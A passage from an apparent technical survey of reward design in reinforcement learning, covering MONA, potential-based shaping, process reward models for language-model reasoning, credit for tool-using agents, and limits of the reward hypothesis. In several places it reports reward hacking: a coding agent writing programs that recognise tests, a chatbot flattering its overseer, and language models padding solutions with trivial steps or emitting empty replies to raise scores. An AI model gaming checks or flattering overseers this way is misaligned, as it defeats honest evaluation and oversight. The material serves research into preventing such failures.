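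This restriction limits what the agent can discover. During its match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. MONA agents can still do better than their overseer, because judging a plan is often easier than thinking of one. But almost by definition they earn less measured reward than agents trained to maximise the whole sum. MONA is still worth using when the measured reward is unreliable, but in January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of the time.

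MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the coding task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot could flatter the overseer to gain approval for its current reply. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. For a very capable agent, these steps might have to be very small.

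## Paying for progress instead of position

MONA and TAMER avoid counting the future more than once by leaving later scores out of the sum. A designer can also keep later scores in the sum, but reward the agent for moving to a better state and penalize it for moving back, instead of rewarding it for every step it spends in a good state. The choice matters most when a task's real reward is so rare that designers want to add intermediate rewards.

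### Why designers add rewards

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes two ways sparse rewards slow learning. The agent may take a very long time to find any reward, and when it finds one, it is hard to identify which actions led to it. If success takes ten particular moves in a row and the agent picks each at random from four, it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

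A limited learner can even do better on the task metric by learning from a different reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, using the original Hungry Thirsty task, where the agent lives for 75,000 steps without a restart. They tried 3,240 reward functions with Q-learning, used the best learning settings they found for each, and counted fed steps over the whole life, including the time spent learning. Many reward functions beat all those that depended only on hunger. All of these gave a hungry agent slightly less reward if it was also thirsty. The best difference was 0.04, and reward functions that valued being free of thirst too highly kept the agent from eating.

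The plainest reward function, which gives a positive reward for being fed and 0 otherwise, did very poorly, although its optimal policy is the right one. Singh and colleagues suspect that this was because it had no negative rewards. The agent's value estimates start near 0, so a hungry agent that receives 0 learns nothing about which actions to avoid. If hunger instead brings a small negative reward, every action the agent has tried looks worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores. Booth and colleagues found that their algorithms could learn from the plain metric, but their runs restarted every 200 steps.

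In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) likewise found that Q-learning agents learn faster from a penalty per step than from a reward at the goal. They look for rewards with a large action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. On the six-cell grid with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal makes going right from A worth 0.81 and bumping into the wall worth 0.729, a gap of 0.081. With −1 per step the gap is 0.729, nine times as large, although the two rules rank all runs in the same order. Sowerby and colleagues also recommend that rewards for subgoals grow as the goal gets closer, so that the agent doesn't need to look as far ahead.

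### The advice to reward only results

The standard textbooks warn against rewarding intermediate steps. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, advise designers to reward a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces, since it might otherwise find a way to take pieces but lose the game. Russell and Norvig, in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it picks up. It can earn more points by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

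This advice is about what a reward measures, and a reward that follows it can still be frequent. For the vacuum cleaner, Russell and Norvig suggest a point for each clean square at each time step, which still measures the result. The task metric in Hungry Thirsty also rewards every step on which the agent is fed. But many tasks have no such frequent measure of the result, and a chess program that has never won needs some other help to learn.

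The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because advocates of dense rewards are concerned with how fast the agent learns, while the textbooks address what it ends up doing. Singh and colleagues' best reward function serves both purposes only because its gap is small. A designer would prefer an added reward that can't change the best policy, however large that reward is.

### Potential-based shaping

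Ng and colleagues found such a form. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for every state, and each step from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On the six-cell grid, a natural potential is minus the number of steps to the goal. That gives A −3, B −2, C −1 and the goal 0. Without discounting, the rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
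| A to B | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B to C | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| C to goal | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| C to B | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| C into the wall | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Stepping from C to B and back gives a total shaping reward of −1 + 1 = 0, so the agent can't accumulate reward by repeating this loop, as it could when moves away from the goal weren't penalized. The bicycle would also have gained nothing by circling if riding away had been penalized as much as riding back was rewarded.

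The cancellation works for any route, because the potential of each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over a trajectory from s₀ to s_N, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

With discounting, the shaping rewards from a single lap may not sum to zero. At γ = 0.9, stepping from C to B earns −0.8 and stepping back earns 1.1, so the first lap has a discounted total of −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19. But an agent that repeats the lap forever collects a discounted total of 1, the same as one that goes straight from C to the goal. Which path is better therefore depends only on the original rewards.

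### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof starts from the Bellman equation, the rule that the optimal value of an action is the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action after that:

Q*(s, a) = mean of [R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = mean of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

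If Q̂ stands for Q* − Φ, this reads

Q̂(s, a) = mean of [R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)],

which is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal action values there. Shaping has lowered the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), and the best action remains the best.

The same subtraction applies to the value of every policy, so shaping doesn't change how policies rank from a given start. This helps when an agent never quite reaches the optimum. Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer adds any other kind of reward, apart from rescaling the original, the best policy will change in some environment. In a particular environment, other changes may also leave the best policy intact, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

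The grid's potential equals the value of each cell under the best policy, so the totals in the table are the optimal advantages, and an agent could act well by looking only one step ahead. Designers rarely know these values but can estimate them. Ng and colleagues did this for a larger grid, where a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They guessed that an agent makes about 0.8 steps of progress per move and set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The agent learned faster with this potential than without shaping, and it also learned faster with half this potential.

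### A better place for the designer's grades

Designers who grade states can use the grades as potentials instead of rewards. Suppose P25, who gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty and 0.3 for being only hungry, had used the task metric as the reward and these grades as potentials. Without discounting, drinking while hungry would add 1.3 to the return once, and getting thirsty again would subtract 1.3. Waiting at the water would earn nothing, so the agent would have no reason to stay there, however far away the food was.

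*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast for a robot learning to walk. Direct shaping adds the current value of Φ to the reward on every step, whereas potential-based shaping rewards improvement in Φ. Φ expresses the same judgement by the designer in both cases, but only direct shaping makes the total reward depend on how long the robot stays in each state.

### Conditions that designers miss

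The sum of the shaping rewards still contains the potential of the last state, γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent ends the episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

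The remedy is to set the potential Φ to zero wherever a run stops. The agent then loses on the last step whatever it gained by reaching states with high potential. Grześ applies this to time limits as well as goals. A state that comes last in one run can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it. The potential can also stay at a cut-off that exists only to restart the simulator, provided the algorithm adds the estimated value of the next state there, because that estimate already has Φ subtracted from it.

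The γ in the shaping term also has to match the one the learner uses. Leaving it out looks harmless, but

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′),

and the last term pays for position again. Suppose a halfway point has a potential of 100, the start and the goal have 0, and reaching the goal earns 50. The agent can wait at the halfway point, and γ is 0.99. With the correct term, going straight on is worth 49.5 and waiting forever is worth 0. Without the γ, going on is worth 50.5 and waiting is worth 100.

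When γ is 1, Ng and colleagues also assume that every policy eventually ends the run. The six-cell grid breaks this assumption because an agent can bump into the wall forever, but the penalty of −1 per step gives such a policy a return of −∞ with or without shaping.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Even correct shaping can slow an agent down. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose value estimates start Φ(s) higher. Suppose an agent on the grid steps from B back to A for the first time. With shaping and estimates that start at 0, its error is −1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = −2. Without shaping but with estimates that start at Φ, its error is −1 + 2 − 3 = −2. Given the same experience, the two agents' estimates differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action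 in a state, so they choose actions in the same way.

A potential is therefore a first guess at the values, and a bad guess can keep an agent from finding the best policy. Suppose the grid's only reward is 1 at the goal, γ is 0.9, and Φ is −10 everywhere except the goal, where it is 0. The shaping term adds 1 for every step that doesn't reach the goal, including bumping into the wall. The best policy is still to reach the goal, which is worth 10.81 from A, compared with 10 for bumping into the wall forever. But if an agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and its first move is into the wall, the estimate for that action rises above 0 while the others stay at 0, so the agent never tries anything else.

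Wiewiora notes that an agent whose value estimates start too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. Estimates that start too high avoid this in deterministic environments. The same effect explains why step penalties help, since an initial estimate of 0 is too high when every reward is negative.

### Scoring a language model's steps

Developers face the same choice when they train language models to solve problems in many steps. They can reward only the final answer, which a program can often check, or they can also use a process reward model, a second network trained to score each step. The language model is the agent, the text so far is the state, and each new step is an action.

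Process reward models first proved useful for picking the best of several finished answers. In training, the model being trained can change its answers to raise its scores, and the usual method adds up the step scores. If one solution has 5 good steps that score 0.9 each and another has 20 trivial steps that score 0.8 each, the totals are 4.5 and 16, so the model gets more reward by padding its solutions.

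Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. Their main experiments gave 5 points for a correct answer and up to 1 for each step. At those rates, a wrong answer with 12 trivial steps at 0.8 earns 9.6, slightly more than a correct one with 5 steps at 0.9. In one example, a model that had to find the tenth term of a sequence went on to write steps containing a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave these steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but any positive score adds to the sum, and the total reached 146.

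Needless steps score well partly because of how researchers label training data. Gao and colleagues had a language model complete each partial solution eight times and labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. Restating the question doesn't prevent a right answer, so it counts as correct. The score is closer to a value than to a reward, but a model trained on these scores receives it again with every step, as the agent in the three-state example did by staying in the middle.

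### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues tested two ways to stop the total from growing. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

reward for step k = min(p_k − η, 0),

where p_k is the step's score. A good step earns nothing and a poor one loses points, so the total can't rise above 0.

Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets 0 because the reward for the final answer covers it. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. These rewards sum to 0.9 from the first step onward, 0.8 from the second and 0.7 from the third. Later scores cancel, so each step gets credit for its own score and for the final answer.

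Delta resembles potential-based shaping but has a different effect. With shaping, the sum of the shaping rewards from any step onward depends only on the state before that step, so it can't favour one action over another. With Delta, the sum is the step's own score, so a better-scoring step still receives more reward. In effect, each step is credited with its own score and the reward for the final answer, but not with the scores of later steps, much as in MONA.

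The next table applies these rules to the two invented solutions, along with the minimum, which another group proposed.

| Rule | 5 steps at 0.9 | 20 steps at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 16 |
| Clip, η = 0.85 | 0 | −1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Gao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with each reward and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems.

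| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The summed scores made the model worse than it was before training. It scored 11.16% after one pass through the data, then declined further. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but they beat rewarding the answer alone by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. For the strongest model in the study, training with both methods raised the MATH score from 83.30% to 83.38% when the model always chose its most likely next word. The gains were larger when the model sampled its words at random.

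### The weakest step

A solution with one wrong step is usually wrong, however good the other steps are. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the sum of step scores with the minimum. Its method, PURE, assigns the lowest score to the worst step and every step before it, and zero to later steps. In practice, PURE reweights the scores so that nearly all the weight falls on the lowest one, then sums them.

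In one example, an answer has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of which are wrong. Summing the step rewards made the planning steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely, so the model could increase its total reward by planning and never calculating. Using the minimum step reward instead made every step less likely, especially the first wrong one.

Training on summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did much better with the other rewards:

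| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score only | 49.3% |
| Minimum step score, with answers checked for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps as training on answers to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The 5-point lead in the last row is less certain, because about 4.5 of those points come from a single benchmark, AMC23. The score there rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, a difference of only nine of its 40 problems. Combining the two kinds of reward also beat checking answers alone on two other base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

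Taking the minimum step score removes the incentive to pad, but it creates an incentive to say less, because each further step can lower the score but never raise it. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, starting at training step 270 in the run they describe in detail. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for such an opening can't reflect that nothing follows. Checking answers for a tenth of the problems prevented these responses.

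Rewarding checked answers can also fail. In another run, with the step scores doubled, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five steps.

### Progress as a reward

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should be its advantage, meaning how much the step improves the chance of a correct answer. A step that only restates the question leaves that chance unchanged and scores 0, however promising the solution already is. When they instead rewarded steps with the estimated chance that a strong model would succeed, the trained models only rephrased the question.

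A separate model, called the prover, measures progress by trying to finish the solution from each point. The model being trained can't be its own prover, because the standard learning algorithm already estimates that model's advantages from the final answers. Adding them again would provide no new information. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can finish the solution after almost any step, good or bad.

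The suggested prover makes K attempts and keeps the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A step that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore raises this probability from 1 − 0.9ᴷ to 1 − 0.7ᴷ.

| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
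| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

When they used this kind of prover to guide a search for answers, four attempts worked best. For training, they used a 2-billion-parameter prover, which worked better than a 9-billion-parameter one, even for training the larger model.

Rewarding progress as well as outcomes improved accuracy on mathematics problems by more than 6 percentage points over rewarding outcomes alone, and needed only a sixth to a fifth as much training data to reach the same accuracy. The experiments used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Earlier process reward models trained on automatic labels had improved accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

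Setlur and colleagues relate progress to potential functions, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. They credit each step only with its own progress and don't add the progress of later steps. If they did, the sum would telescope to the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step. The step can't affect that chance, so on average training would push the model in the same direction as the outcome reward does. Crediting each step separately gives the model new information but loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The model might learn steps that help the prover but not itself, so their analysis requires that the prover and the model not differ too much in which steps help them.

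### Rewards for agents that use tools

Agents that search the web, edit files or talk to customers may take dozens of turns before anyone can judge the result. According to *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), developers increasingly train these agents on a single reward, given at the end when a program checks the final state of a database or file system.

Standard methods then give every turn the same credit. As *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) explains, a common algorithm called GRPO runs the agent several times on one task and compares the results. If one run in four succeeds and all have the same number of turns, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every turn of the successful run gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and every turn of the failed runs gets about −0.6. Padding a run with extra turns doesn't raise these numbers, because each turn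 counts the final reward once, however many turns there are.

The drawback is that every turn in a run gets the same advantage, whether it is a useful question, a mistake or the later repair of that mistake, as *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out. If all the runs succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. The paper proposes keeping the final reward and adding credit for each reply based on how the user reacts to it.

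The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes other methods that score individual turns by training a network to estimate each turn's value, asking a language model to judge it, or deriving its score from final outcomes.

*TRACE* (2026) rewards an agent for progress after each tool call, based on the change in a frozen model's estimate of how likely the known correct answer is. In a simplified version, the reward is the change in the natural logarithm of this probability. A search that raises the probability from 5% to 20% earns 1.39. Repeating the search leaves it at 20% and earns 0, while a better search that raises it from 20% to 60% earns 1.10. TRACE reports faster learning on long searches, but the method needs a known correct answer, which a customer-service task may not have.

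Work published in 2026 still relies mainly on a reward for the whole run, and mostly uses turn-level scores to supplement it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that many methods derive their turn-level signals from outcomes, and that researchers still mainly evaluate agents by whether the whole run succeeds. No turn-level method appears to have become standard.

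*Coverage, Not Targeting* disputes the premise that agents need more precisely targeted credit. A program that checks for changes in a database can score only the steps that change something. It can't distinguish a useful search from a useless one, because neither alters the records. Even on the most favourable common benchmark the paper examined, such a program could score only about 40% of the steps. The paper argues that without a human or a language model to judge the rest, developers have little choice but to spread the final reward evenly over all the steps.

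## What summed state scores cannot express

The designer could have addressed the failures described so far by choosing different numbers, rewarding changes in state instead of the states themselves, or using the task metric as the reward. These remedies all assume that suitable numbers exist. In 2004, Richard Sutton stated this assumption in general form as the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal.

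### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward function that conveys it to the agent. They consider three forms that the task could take:

- a set of acceptable policies, each of which should earn more than any policy outside the set
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, for example one that favours runs that reach the goal safely in under 30 steps or a subgoal in under 20.

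The orderings can also distinguish between suboptimal policies, such as waiting forever at the start of a grid and walking into a fire.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers only Markov reward functions, in which the reward depends on the current state, action and next state but not on earlier steps. It proves that each of the three kinds of task it studies includes some tasks that no such function can express.

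### Two rooms and two colours

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent walks back and forth between rooms X and Y and shows a red or green light in each. The designer wants a different colour in each room and doesn't mind which room gets which.

Let m and n be the discounted numbers of visits to X and Y. The lights don't affect the agent's movement, so m and n are the same for every policy. Let x_red be the reward for showing red in X, and define the other rewards similarly.

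| Light in X | Light in Y | Acceptable | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Yes | m·x_red + n·y_green |
| Green | Red | Yes | m·x_green + n·y_red |
| Red | Red | No | m·x_red + n·y_red |
| Green | Green | No | m·x_green + n·y_green |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to m(x_red + x_green) + n(y_red + y_green), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger. The totals are equal, so no choice of rewards or discount factor can express this task. If the two acceptable policies tie for the highest return, the other two must tie with them.

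The reward for showing red in X can't depend on the colour shown in Y. The same problem arises on a grid if the designer wants the agent to pick any one of the four directions and always move that way, because the right move in each cell depends on the agent's moves in other cells.

### Finding a reward function or ruling one out

For a known environment and a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm by Abel and colleagues checks for this problem in four steps:

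1. List the neighbours of the acceptable policies, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Compute the visitation of every policy on both lists.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every neighbour's return to be lower by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

The rewards express the task if the largest ε is above zero, and no reward function does if it is zero. In the two-room example, both unacceptable policies are neighbours, and the sums above force ε to be zero.

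Checking the neighbours is enough because an agent can improve any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time. An agent that moves this way from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable optimum must pass through a neighbour. The starting policy earns no more than that neighbour, which earns less than every acceptable policy. With 10 states, 2 actions and one acceptable policy, the algorithm compares that policy with 10 neighbours instead of all 1,023 alternatives.

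The algorithm can also look for one reward function that works in several environments. Abel and colleagues prove that there may be none, even if each environment has a suitable reward function. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will work in may therefore be unable to write a reward function that works in all of them. This problem doesn't arise in Hungry Thirsty, because its task metric works in every layout.

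Experiments tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the counterexample is not an isolated case, but people don't choose tasks at random, so the results can't show how often designers will meet an inexpressible task.

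### The axioms behind a reward function

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from a designer's preferences over gambles on histories, instead of preferences over policies. A history is a sequence of observations and actions. If two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, they produce the same histories, so the designer can't prefer one because it would act better in that state.

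A Markov reward function can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy the five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer ranks any two gambles or finds them equally good | Pursuing justice and mercy without being able to compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
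| Independence | Mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportion keeps their order | Delivering parcels with a limit on average energy use |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Delivering parcels but accepting no chance of a crash, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories scales the difference between them by a factor fixed by that step | Showing different colours in the two rooms |

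The first four axioms are enough to give every complete history a utility, u. The designer could then reward the agent after each step by the amount that step raised the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, but calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened.

Temporal γ-indifference removes the need for this memory. Let t be a step, and let A and B be two possible continuations. Written in utilities, the axiom is

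u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Moving the terms for A to one side and those for B to the other gives

u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t, then B) − γ(t)u(B).

The left side doesn't mention B and the right side doesn't mention A, so both must equal a number that depends only on t. Call that number r(t). Then

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is a reward for the step plus a discounted value for what follows. The discount factor here may vary from step to step, as in Pitis's cliff example.

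The two-room task breaks this axiom because showing green in Y is better than showing red if the agent has just shown red in X, but worse if it has just shown green in X. Multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can't reverse its sign.

### What it means to reject an axiom

Transitivity is hard to reject because a goal with circular preferences may have no best outcome, but the other axioms exclude goals that reasonable people might hold.

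*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness with the example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which may have no common measure. Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. If they are equally good, a small improvement to one should settle the choice, but it may not help someone who can't compare them. A reward function still gives each a number, so the agent acts on a comparison that the designer never made.

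The Allais paradox challenges independence. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of one million from both options in the first choice gives the second choice, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million as well. An expected sum of state scores can't represent both of their actual preferences, because it always satisfies independence.

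A limit on an average creates a similar conflict. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average:

| Plan | Parcels | Mean energy | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 9 | 14 | No |
| Even chance of A or staying parked | 2.5 | 7 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or staying parked | 4.5 | 9 | Yes |

In this example, staying parked delivers nothing and uses 4 units. The designer prefers plan A to plan B, but prefers the mixture containing B when each is mixed with staying parked. The limit also breaks continuity, because adding even a tiny chance of B to A exceeds it. No mixture of A and B is therefore exactly as good as a plan that delivers 3 parcels within the limit.

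Rejecting continuity can also mean putting one aim strictly above another. In the driving example, a designer could use a large penalty to rule out even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, but would need an infinite penalty to rule out any chance at all, whatever the benefit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that the mathematician Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and replaced the single utility with several dimensions.

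One possible defence of the axioms is that people who violate them are making mistakes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* responds this way to psychological research on human irrationality, arguing that a goal is distinct from how well someone pursues it. This defence works for slips and miscalculations but is less convincing for the Allais choices, which some people stand by after hearing how they violate the axioms.

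### Rewards with several components

A designer can use several rewards when one is too restrictive. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) gives each step a vector of rewards and sets a minimum for the total of each component. A policy is acceptable if it meets all the minimums.

This solves the two-room task with two components. The first gives +1 for each green light and must total at least 2. The second gives −1 for each green light and must total at least −8. Together they require the discounted number of green lights to be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9 and a start in X, the totals are:

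| Light in X | Light in Y | Discounted green lights | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 0 | No |
| Red | Green | 4.74 | Yes |
| Green | Red | 5.26 | Yes |
| Green | Green | 10 | No |

Miura proves that this approach works for any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visitation as an unacceptable one. In the polytope of possible visitations, every deterministic policy is at a corner, so no mixture of acceptable policies can have the same visitation as an unacceptable one. A hyperplane can therefore separate each unacceptable policy from all the acceptable ones, and each hyperplane requires one component of the reward. The reward needs at most as many components as there are unacceptable policies, and one hyperplane often excludes several of them.

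A single reward with a minimum return can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same visitation as a mixture of unacceptable ones. In the two-room example, an even mixture of the two acceptable policies shows each colour half the time in each room, and so does an even mixture of the two unacceptable ones, so no single reward and minimum can separate them.

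That overlap is also a weakness of the two-component solution. An agent that tosses a coin in every room has 5 discounted green lights on average, so it meets both minimums. But it shows the same colour in neighbouring visits half the time, which the designer wanted to prevent. Miura's guarantee covers only deterministic policies. The coin-tossing agent has the same average visits as an agent that picks one of the acceptable policies at the start and sticks to it, so any objective that depends only on those averages gives the same result for both agents.

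### Goals about visitation itself

Some goals are about the averages, such as exploring a building evenly. Suppose an agent starts in a hall, enters the left or right room, returns to the hall and chooses again. If it goes left with probability p, its long-run shares of time are 1/2 in the hall, p/2 on the left and (1 − p)/2 on the right. With rewards L and R for the two rooms, and 0 for the hall, its average reward is

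½ × [pL + (1 − p)R].

The best p is 1 if L is larger and 0 if R is larger. If they are equal, every p is equally good. No fixed rewards can make p = ½ the only best choice, because a sum that is linear in visitation always has a maximum at a corner of the polytope, and p = ½ isn't a corner.

The designer can instead maximise a curved function of visitation, such as its entropy,

H(d) = −sum over states of d(s) × log d(s).

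Here d(s) is the share of time spent in state s. Entropy is highest when the shares are as equal as the environment allows, which in this example means p = ½. Researchers call such problems convex reinforcement learning because maximising entropy is the same as minimising its negative, which is convex.

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) solves the problem by changing the rewards as the agent learns. At each stage, the algorithm rewards states according to how much a little more time there would increase the entropy. If the agent has gone left 75% of the time so far, the left room's share of visitation is 0.375 and the right room's is 0.125. Up to a constant shared by all states, the rewards are −log 0.375 = 0.98 on the left and −log 0.125 = 2.08 on the right. The best policy for these rewards goes right, so the algorithm adds a little of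 that policy to the mixture, measures visitation again and updates the rewards. Once the shares are equal, both rooms have the same reward.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) describes a wider class of these problems as a game between an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and a second player that keeps adjusting the agent's rewards. The approach also covers limits on average costs and matching a demonstrator's visitation. It partly supports the reward hypothesis, since the agent only maximises summed rewards. But the fixed goal is the curved function of visitation, which no single set of rewards defines.

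Visitation is an average over many possible runs, but a deployed agent may get only one. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this difference can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent in the hall has time for two trips and chooses a room each time by coin toss. It visits each room once on average, but half the time it enters the same room twice. An agent that remembers its first trip can always visit both. The expected visits are the same for both agents, so an objective based on them scores the agents equally.

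### Putting history into the state

The standard reply to many of these examples is that the state was missing information. In the two rooms, the designer can add the last colour shown to the state and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent shows a different one. An agent that alternates between red and green then receives 1 at every step after the first, while the coin-tosser receives 0.5 on average. In the hall, the designer can add the last room visited to the state and reward the agent for choosing the other one.

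Adding history to the state only partly helps when the designer penalises variance. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If the penalty is heavy enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if the state includes the first result, which also lets a reward function make that choice optimal. But a variance penalty violates independence, so no reward function will rank every policy as the designer does, however much history the state contains.

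Adding history to the state can repair only violations of temporal γ-indifference. It doesn't help a designer who can't compare two aims, or who wants to limit average energy use across runs. If the designer wants to limit energy use in every run, adding the energy used so far to the state is enough, because the reward function can then penalise the agent for exceeding the limit.

### A reward machine for fetching coffee

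A state that includes the entire history would quickly become too large to learn from. An agent with two actions has over a million possible action sequences after 20 steps, and it may never see the same one twice. A reward machine records only the parts of the history that the task needs. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*.

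In one example, a robot has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office. Suppose it starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells, with the coffee machine at the left end and the office at the right end. If the robot is rewarded for reaching the office, it goes straight there without the coffee. If it knows only which cell it is in, it can't follow the right plan whatever the reward, because it has to go left from the middle cell the first time and right the second time.

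The reward machine keeps track of the stage of the task:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Reaches the coffee machine | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Carrying coffee | Anything else | Carrying coffee | 0 |

The state now includes both the agent's cell and the stage, so the reward is Markov again. Reaching the office without coffee earns nothing. The best policy takes 2 steps left and then 4 steps right, for a return of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

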